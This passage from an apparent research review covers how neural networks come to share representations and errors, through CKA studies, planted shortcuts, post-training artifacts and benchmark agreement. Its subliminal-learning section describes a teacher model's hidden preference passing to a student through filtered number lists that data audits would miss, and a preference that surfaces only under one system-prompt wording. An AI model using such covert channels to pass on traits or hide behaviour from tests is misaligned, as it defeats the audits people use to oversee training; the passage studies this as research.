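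The result is more encouraging for linear transducers, whose states are vectors that change by linear operations. If a behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest linear machines for all sufficiently similar behaviours map onto one common machine, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes regards this as some theoretical support for convergence, assuming that neural networks contain such machines. The networks would also have to contain the smallest ones, or something close to them. The theorem also applies to false behaviours, so if two models have both learned to copy *c*, the structure they share will be a machine for copying *c*.

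Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared pairs of small convolutional networks that reached similar accuracy after different early training. The networks in each pair started with the same weights. One trained on MNIST digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, with the examples in the same order, for 10,000 updates. Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

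Of 20 pairs of networks, 16 matched in accuracy, and their CKA when they matched, averaged over two layers, was 0.86. In a longer run with five pairs, CKA was 0.85 after 10,000 updates and 0.81 after 50,000, so extra training on identical data did not make the networks more similar. The difference between the networks also didn't depend on the two groups having different labels. In another version, one network trained first on upright digits and then on digits rotated by 90 degrees, and the other trained on them in the reverse order. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average CKA of 0.84.

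The networks retained similar information about the digits under both training histories. Mutlu froze the trained networks and fitted new linear classifiers to one of their layers. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracy differed by an average of 0.09 points between the two histories. With 25 examples per digit, the difference was about one point, but the evidence for it was borderline (p = 0.056).

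The behaviour of Mutlu's networks converged less than the title suggests, however. After the 10,000 updates, average error rates were similar for the two training orders, at 1.40% and 1.52%, but paired networks disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. If they had never been wrong on the same image, they would have disagreed on about 2.9%. Assuming these figures refer to the same test images, both networks in a pair were wrong on at most about 0.17% of them, so their mistakes were almost entirely different. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, even networks trained on separate samples disagreed only about as often as each one was wrong, which here would be about 1.5%.

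It is unclear how much of the internal difference comes from the order of the digit groups. Comparing two networks with the same history but differently shuffled examples would provide a baseline, but Mutlu reports no such comparison. The baseline similarity may be well below 1, because Johannes Mehrer and colleagues found, in work from 2018 and 2020, that changing only the starting weights can strongly affect the intermediate and higher layers of image networks.

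The type of unit may matter too. Mutlu replaced ReLU units with LeakyReLU units, which still respond slightly to negative inputs and so can keep learning from them. After 50,000 updates, CKA was 0.89 instead of 0.85, and disagreement was 1.4% instead of 2.6%. All five pairs changed in the same direction, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

### Overlapping data and overlapping tasks

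Li and colleagues varied how much training data two models shared, while keeping the task and the size of the training sets fixed. In each class, a fraction α of the examples was identical in both training sets, and the rest were unique to each. The models are a same-sample pair at α = 1 and a fresh-sample pair at α = 0, although the two samples at α = 0 still come from one finite dataset.

The comparison covered ResNet-18 classifiers on three collections of photographs, variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10, and small language models on Shakespeare or simple children's stories. Each image setting used ten pairs of models with different seeds, and each text setting used six. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the similarity of two models' representations, generally rose as the datasets overlapped more, with a few exceptions among the autoencoders. It also rose with overlap on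 unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of house numbers shown to networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Models would produce this pattern if they inherited accidents from a shared sample, but also if they memorised the same unusual images without relying on any misleading correlation. CKA can't distinguish the two cases. The similarity that remains at α = 0 is equally ambiguous, because the models still share the task, the sampler and the learner's bias.

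Li and colleagues also varied the overlap between tasks. In one experiment, both models trained on the same number of classes and shared a fraction α of them. Raising α increased the shared data as well as the shared task. CKA mostly rose with α, but it fell on familiar images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to features spreading over a wider range when the overlap is high. This explanation is doubtful because uniform scaling of the features doesn't change CKA. The familiar test images appear to have come from the classes both models had trained on, so the test set changed with α, and that change could itself have affected the score.

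The ColorShapeDigit800K dataset was built to separate the effects of task and data. Each image combines one of 8 shapes, one of 10 digits and one of 10 colours. Both models in a pair trained on identical images with different labels, except at the highest overlap, where both identified all three attributes, giving 800 classes. At the lowest overlap, one model identified the shape and the other the digit. In the middle, each identified two attributes, one of them shared. If a network gave each attribute in its task one unit of equal variance and ignored the rest, the formula for uncorrelated features would predict CKA scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 from lowest to highest overlap. Measured CKA also increased with overlap. Average accuracy was at least 98.5% for every labelling, so the low similarity was not due to a model failing to learn its task.

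Li and colleagues summarise the strength of these relationships with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together. A high value means that overlap predicts the score well, but it doesn't show whether the score rises or falls, or by how much. For example, mutual information would be high even if CKA rose only from 0.80 to 0.81, as long as the rise was perfectly regular. The task overlap figure also comes from different images than the other two, so the ranking is only weak evidence that sharing tasks matters more than sharing data.

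None of these experiments tests whether the representations the models share are accurate. If every triangle in ColorShapeDigit800K had been red, and every other shape had its own colour, a model asked for the shape could use the colour instead. Two models that did so might be very similar internally, and greater overlap would still raise their CKA. All the models were also small, and each was compared only with models of the same design.

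### A world of cities

Park's city experiments come closer to testing for shared world structure, because the true coordinates are known and models trained on entirely different tasks can be compared. The models were six-layer transformers that read each question one character at a time. Every city had a random four-digit identifier that gave no information about its location. Each task had a million training questions, and every model processed 42 million questions in total, counting repeats.

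After training, Park extracted 256 numbers for each city from the fifth layer and tried to use a linear fit to predict the city's coordinates from them. When models were trained on one task each, this worked almost perfectly for six of the seven tasks. The seventh, deciding whether two line segments cross, was too hard to learn alone, but models learned it when they were also trained on any other task.

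Models trained on a single task all contained the map but arranged it differently. Average CKA between some pairs of tasks was as low as 0.48, and models trained on distances, which placed the cities along thread-like structures, differed most from the rest. Training on two tasks made the models much more alike, with average CKA above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations that Park compared. Among models with no tasks in common, average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks each, in all but the earliest of the four layers measured. It was at least 0.89 between models trained on the same two tasks with different seeds, so training on entirely different tasks reduced similarity only slightly more than changing the seed did.

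Chance can't explain scores this high. If two networks each represented n inputs with d units of independent random noise, their expected CKA would be about d/(n + d), which is roughly 0.05 for 256 units and 4,500 cities. Shared training questions can't explain them either, since the models answered different kinds of question. The models trained on more tasks didn't simply perform better, because the successful single-task models were also accurate. The tasks did share the cities and their positions, which makes Park's experiment the closest available test of whether a common world produces common representations. It supports one of Huh and colleagues' arguments, that few representations suit many tasks at once.

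Park planted no artifact, though, so the models had no alternative to the coordinates as a basis for their answers. All the models in the comparison had the same architecture, so it is unclear how much of the similarity came from a shared inductive bias. They also shared the same city identifiers and question format.

Cities whose identifiers began with 0 formed separate clusters in the models' internal representations, even though the identifiers were random. Park suggests that the models learned to treat a leading zero as the sign of an identifier because numerical answers never begin with an extra zero. Park excluded these cities, about a tenth of the total, before calculating CKA.

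Leaving them in could have distorted the scores. Suppose two networks each represent cities by two features of variance 1, all four features are unrelated, and both networks also shift the leading-zero cities by 5 units along a separate direction. If a tenth of the cities have leading zeros, the shift adds a feature with variance 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.25. The CKA between the networks is then 2.25² / (2 + 2.25²), or about 0.72, although they share only a response to how the identifiers are written. An experimenter who didn't know about the quirk might mistake this for a shared map.

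Park also added 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic Ocean to test whether a model would fit them into its map. A model that already knew all seven tasks was trained further on questions about these cities, from two tasks at a time. Park then fitted a linear probe on the original cities and used it to locate the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the further training included the distance task than when it didn't. A model trained on the fictional cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors. A model can thus have a clean map of familiar inputs and still store new ones outside it, which similarity measured on the familiar inputs would not reveal.

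### Sorting models by their shortcuts

A similarity measure should give a higher score to two models that share a shortcut than to a pair in which only one model uses it. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures on this in *ReSi*, as part of a benchmark covering image, language and graph models. The graph models classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training data and varied how often it gave the correct label. In photographs, the shortcut was a small coloured dot at a random position, with one colour for each class. In text, it was an extra token before the sentence, and in graphs, it was an extra set of node features that encoded a label.

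Each group contained five models trained with different seeds on shortcuts of the same reliability. In the image test, for example, the shortcut was random for one group, correct at least 75% of the time for another, and always correct for a third. Klabunde and colleagues compared the models' representations on test inputs with random shortcuts, and many of these inputs were conflict probes.

A measure succeeds if it scores pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups. The benchmark summarises this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ordering. A random ordering scores about the proportion of pairs that belong to the same group, which is 30 out of 105, or 0.29, for three groups of five. The table gives results for one network of each type: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on sentences from film reviews and ResNet-18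 on photographs.

| Measure | What it compares | Graph | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Inner products between inputs | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Representational similarity analysis | Rank order of the correlations between inputs | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Distance left after the best rotation | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Second-order cosine similarity | How close each input is to its nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
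| Jaccard similarity | Which inputs are nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | Best-correlated directions, after removing minor ones | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | Best-correlated directions, weighted by importance | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| GULP | Predictions of linear models fitted to each representation | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude difference | Length of the average representation | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

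CKA sorted the image and graph models perfectly but did little better than chance on BERT. Yet the groups of BERT models behaved differently, with clearly separated accuracies on inputs with random shortcuts. CKA may have done poorly because the models started from different pretrained copies of BERT, and differences between those copies could have outweighed the effect of the shortcut, as *a* and *b* outweighed the label in the toy world. Measures based on nearest neighbours did better, though far from perfectly.

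Success on one network also didn't guarantee success on another. On the same Flickr data, CKA scored 1.00 for GraphSAGE but only 0.28 and 0.33 for two other graph networks, GCN and GAT. The shortcut had affected GraphSAGE especially strongly, so the groups of GCN and GAT models may have been harder to distinguish. But second-order cosine similarity sorted the GCN models perfectly, so their representations did differ in a way that CKA missed. A high overall ranking didn't guarantee success at detecting shortcuts either. CKA ranked first among all the measures for language when Klabunde and colleagues combined their tests, despite its poor result on BERT's shortcuts.

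Klabunde and colleagues made the test easier for the similarity measures by leaving out groups of models whose accuracy on inputs with random shortcuts overlapped too much. Anyone with those inputs and their labels could have sorted the remaining models by accuracy alone. A similarity measure doesn't need labels, but the experimenter still has to know what the shortcut is to randomise it. The test also ranks pairs of models against one another. Without a reference group, a single score of 0.8 between two unfamiliar models would not show whether they share a shortcut.

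The shortcuts in this test are also sampler artifacts, since each colour keeps its meaning whenever the experimenters generate new training data. An experimenter could instead plant a different accident in each of several samples, then compare CKA scores for pairs of models trained on the same sample and pairs trained on different samples. Higher scores for same-sample pairs would show that the sample affects the representations, but not that the planted feature is responsible. A more direct test would be to flip only that feature and measure how much each model's representation changes, though only a changed answer would show that the model had inherited the artifact.

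## Language models: controlled training and observations of deployed systems

Researchers can control most of what goes into training a small language model, or into the last stage of training a large one. They can usually study deployed models only by asking them questions and comparing the answers. Controlled experiments therefore help explain the agreement people observe among deployed models.

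### When the data fit several rules

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on data that fit more than one rule, then recorded which rule the networks followed on new inputs. In one task, the only training example paired an input of 40 *a*s with an output of 40 *b*s, which fits both "output as many *b*s as there are *a*s" and "always output 40 *b*s".

In a second task, each training input had nine symbols, and the output was the middle one, which was also the fifth. The test used longer and shorter inputs, for which the "middle" and "fifth" rules gave different outputs. In a third task, each of 40 symbols had its own output, and the word "thrice" before a symbol tripled that output. The training data included "thrice" with only 36 of the symbols, and the test used it with the other four.

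Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared an LSTM (a network that reads its input one symbol at a time), an LSTM with an attention mechanism, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained each one 100 times with different seeds. The table shows the share of seeds that followed a rule on every test input.

| Task | Rule | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
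| 40 *a*s | Match the number of *a*s | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 *a*s | Always output 40 *b*s | 0% | 0% | over 90% | over 97% |
| Nine symbols | Output the middle symbol | 5% | 30% | 0% | 69% |
| Nine symbols | Output the fifth symbol | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Thrice" | Triple the output | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| "Thrice" | Ignore "thrice" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |

The four learners had identical data, so the differences between them must come from their inductive biases. All 100 convolutional networks output the fifth symbol, but none of the transformers followed that rule. Someone who had seen only the convolutional networks might have concluded that the data required it.

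Counting perfect scores misses weaker biases, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured how easily each learner learned each rule. They revealed the rule's answers a few at a time, retrained the learner after each step, and added up −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the learner gave each answer before training on it. A lower total means an easier rule. For the LSTM without attention, the total was 31 for the middle-symbol rule and 62 for the fifth-symbol rule, so it was biased toward the middle symbol even though only 5% of seeds followed that rule perfectly.

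Changing the size of the networks or their dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings. But an earlier study had found that LSTMs preferred position-based rules to hierarchical ones, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference in results to that study's low dropout rate. If they are right, a network's bias depends on its training settings as well as its design.

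Which example a network happened to receive also affected the rule it learned. When the training example turned 10 *a*s into 20 *b*s, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten. When it turned 20 *a*s into 40 *b*s, 94% learned to double. Doubling fits both examples. Two of these networks trained on different examples would usually disagree, as if a planted accident had misled one of them, even though the learner's bias determined how each responded to its example. Learners with the same bias can therefore reach different answers when the sample is redrawn, at least when it is this small.

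Even models with the same architecture and training example could learn different rules. Of the LSTMs with attention trained on 10 *a*s, 40% added ten to the input length, 28% doubled it and 18% always output 20 *b*s.

### One dataset, a hundred models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar split with ordinary text. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

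On new MNLI pairs, the 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. Since each model was right only about 84% of the time, two models must typically have given the same wrong answer on at least about 9% of the pairs, over half of each model's errors. All 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, about a third of each model's errors. Some of those pairs have doubtful labels, so some of the shared errors come from the labels rather than the models.

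The models scored almost equally on MNLI but differed far more on the word-overlap probes in HANS. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Models trained on the same sample can therefore make different errors, even when the sample contains a strong artifact.

All 100 models failed another kind of probe, with none scoring above 4% on pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor". Testing only passive sentences would have suggested that the models inherited the artifact equally, while testing only swapped subjects and objects would have suggested that inheritance depended on the seed.

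McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this. Models that relied on word overlap and models that used syntax settled in separate basins (regions of low error with higher error between them).

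The experiment can't separate the errors caused by MNLI from those caused by BERT's pretraining, because all 100 models shared both. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining would make the models vary even more. Training some of the models on separate samples of sentence pairs would test MNLI's contribution.

### Planting patterns in post-training data

Most language models go through post-training, a final stage that makes a text predictor more useful as an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted misleading patterns at this stage and compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a chosen response word by word. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one.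 Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from individual responses marked as good or bad.

They applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each of nine datasets had two versions, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. In one arithmetic dataset, only the correct solutions contained "the", "number" or "in". In another, an extra instruction such as "divide it by 20" kept the correct answers between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy on a wider range of test questions, averaged over the three models.

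| Planted pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: certain words in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
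| Documents: answer in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: "no answer" always chosen | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: a vocabulary of three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Scores on the two remaining datasets, which also tested instruction-following, were mostly near zero under all conditions.

SFT on the "no answer" data had the clearest effect. The largest model's accuracy fell the most, from 47.2% to 7.0%. Planting words or dates in correct answers barely changed accuracy, but the models may still have picked up those patterns. A solution can include the word "number" and still be correct, so the test questions were not conflict probes. Counting how often the trained models used the planted words would be more informative for these datasets.

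Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, SFT did better on most questions about documents, and DPO's scores changed least as the pattern became more common. But DPO and KTO may simply have changed the models less. SFT used three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO used one, and its learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) was about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. Comparing the trained models with the originals would show how much each method changed them.

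Each combination of size, dataset, method and proportion also had only one trained model, 162 in all. Given how much McCoy and colleagues' models differed across seeds, changes of one or two points could easily be noise. The rise from 53.8% to 64.3% for SFT with restricted answers is less likely to be noise, since all three sizes improved, but an inherited artifact would have lowered the figure.

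### A preference hidden in numbers

In all these datasets, a careful reader could have found the misleading pattern. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where a reader would have almost no chance, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The experimenter instructs a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
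2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any response that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. The experimenter trains a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
5. The experimenter asks the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student based on Qwen2.5-7B chose "cat" in 91.1% of its responses, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Training on numbers therefore does not by itself make a model favour cats.

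The teacher is the sampler in this experiment. Its preference changes which numbers it produces, so new lists would tend to have the same skew. The student reproduces the skew and also acquires the preference, even though the preference appears nowhere in the numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' theory attributes this to shared starting weights, and a simplified calculation shows how it could work. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student and acquired its preference through a small change δ in its weights. Let the matrix J contain the effect of each weight on each output for a given input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, even if the input is a list of numbers. One small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

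δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs depend on them differently, and the result no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which fits this account. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the account more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia and OLMo, small open models whose training histories are known. The table shows how often a student favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among such students.

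| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
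| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row had many more successes than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. It still helps a lot, since transfer was by far the strongest within one model. But in OLMo, sharing the training text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights, which the calculation above doesn't explain.

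Checking what two models share can be difficult even when both are published. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for some published Pythia models after discovering that they had the same starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones.

To investigate how the numbers carry the preference, they also recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's responses, then replaced all the numbers in another model's responses with independent random draws at those frequencies. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier work with larger models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its responses removed most of the effect. The signal may therefore be a simple skew in frequencies for some models, while for others it may depend on the order of the numbers.

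Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard auditing of the training data would miss such signals. Reading the lists or searching them for animal names would surely miss them. If the signal lies in frequencies, a statistical comparison with numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher could reveal that something had changed. But it wouldn't reveal that the change concerned cats, and someone who received only the data might not have an unbiased copy.

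The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the correction. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

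The wording around a question could hide the preference almost completely. Nief and colleagues trained one student to prefer wolves under an introductory instruction that said it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of responses with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction said it was Qwen, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. A test can therefore fail to detect an inherited preference because it differs from the training data in a detail the experimenter considers irrelevant.

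Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the number lists affected transfer much more than the seed used to train the student. Two datasets sampled from the same teacher can therefore differ considerably in how well they transmit its preference, so a single dataset is not enough to judge a teacher.

Other kinds of training data can carry a preference between models more easily. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues also had students write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those of animal names even when no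 animal appears in the text. In a version limited to the most likely words, transfer fell sharply when they removed those names from the calculation.

### Shared errors on multiple-choice questions

Correlated answers among deployed models could come from any of these sources. Kim and colleagues, whose Helm results showed pairs of models choosing the same wrong option 60% of the time, also analysed a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models. The models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance, and every pair exceeded the chance rate.

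In a regression on the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's rate of shared wrong answers, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for these factors. The regression on the Helm data implies a rate of about 52% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation below average accuracy, and about 74% for two that are both one standard deviation above.

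This could mean that better models are converging on the same misconceptions, but a faulty answer key would produce a similar trend. Suppose that 3% of the answers in the key to a four-option multiple-choice test are wrong, and that models know the true answers independently of one another and guess at random when they don't. Two models that each know 60% of the answers would choose the same option on about 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that each know 95%, the figure would be about 92%, because on most of those questions both would have chosen the true answer. Repeating the analysis on questions with carefully verified answers would show how much of the trend remains.

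Whatever their cause, shared errors are a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to score the others and found that these judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

The format of a question can also make errors coincide. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a group might mean that the questions require the same missing knowledge. Ali first had single models answer the same questions many times. Groups appeared when all the questions in a round shared a random seed or the same worked examples, but not in 12 experiments where every answer had its own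 seed. The model's knowledge hadn't changed between rounds, so the groups came from the way Ali ran the test.

Ali then gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in the results depended on which letter marked the correct option. When Ali moved the options to different letters without changing the questions, the pattern followed the letters. A pattern caused by missing knowledge would have stayed with the questions. After the move, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.64 with the pattern expected from the new letter, and −0.06 to 0.16 with the question's own earlier result. Moving the options works much like a conflict probe, because a preference for a letter and knowledge of the answer then predict different choices.

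If models prefer the same letter when guessing, they could often agree on wrong answers. Two models that choose "A" for 80% of their guesses and divide the rest evenly will pick the same option on about 74% of the questions that both guess wrong, compared with a third if they guessed evenly among all four letters. To remove this effect, Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the correct option in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences succeeds with probability p_A·p_B·p_C·p_D, which can't exceed (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it vanished when Ali kept just one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

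Letter preference probably explains little of Kim and colleagues' main result. Much of Ali's effect depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Kim and colleagues, however, found the most agreement among accurate models. Ali also recorded only whether answers were right, so the analysis could not show whether two models chose the same wrong option.

### Shared errors in forecasts

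Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, avoided answer keys by using 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are known, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a probability for each event. Spiro defined a model's error as

e = p − o,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of the three pairs of models had correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters.

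But both errors include the outcome, and this alone can make them strongly correlated. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1. More realistically, suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters give those events an average probability of 65% and the others 35%. Each forecast varies independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two errors share a variance of 0.35², or 0.1225, and each has a total variance of 0.1225 + 0.04 = 0.1625, so their correlation is 0.1225/0.1625, or about 0.75.

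The only source of error these two forecasters share is that both are too cautious. Their average squared error is 0.1625, close to the 0.161 that Spiro reports for Claude. A correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 is therefore not strong evidence that the models share specific misconceptions. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the effect of the shared outcome and better show whether they do.

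Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters across five subject categories. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Such inherited biases would be a sampler artifact on a very large scale. However, the correlation is based on only five categories (p = 0.053), and measuring people and models against the same outcomes could again have raised it. For questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, with only 60 questions in total.

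Spiro lists three possible reasons for the models' similarity: overlapping training data, similar post-training on human feedback, and similar architectures. Neither the study nor the leaderboard data can separate them. Two models from one company may share training text, post-training data, architecture and settings, so a regression coefficient for "same company" combines their effects. Outsiders can't vary these factors one at a time in a finished model.

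Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't measure how much two models' data overlap. Full disclosure would let them measure it, but wouldn't show whether an error came from the shared documents or from patterns found across the whole web. Bommasani and colleagues could compare models trained on shared and separate samples because they drew the samples themselves. Researchers can't get a separate sample of the whole web, because a new crawl would find many of the same pages, along with text written by earlier models. If training on such text can pass on a model's traits, two new models could resemble each other because both learned from a third. A developer may also train one model directly on another's outputs without disclosing it, which could produce very high agreement between two models with no public link.
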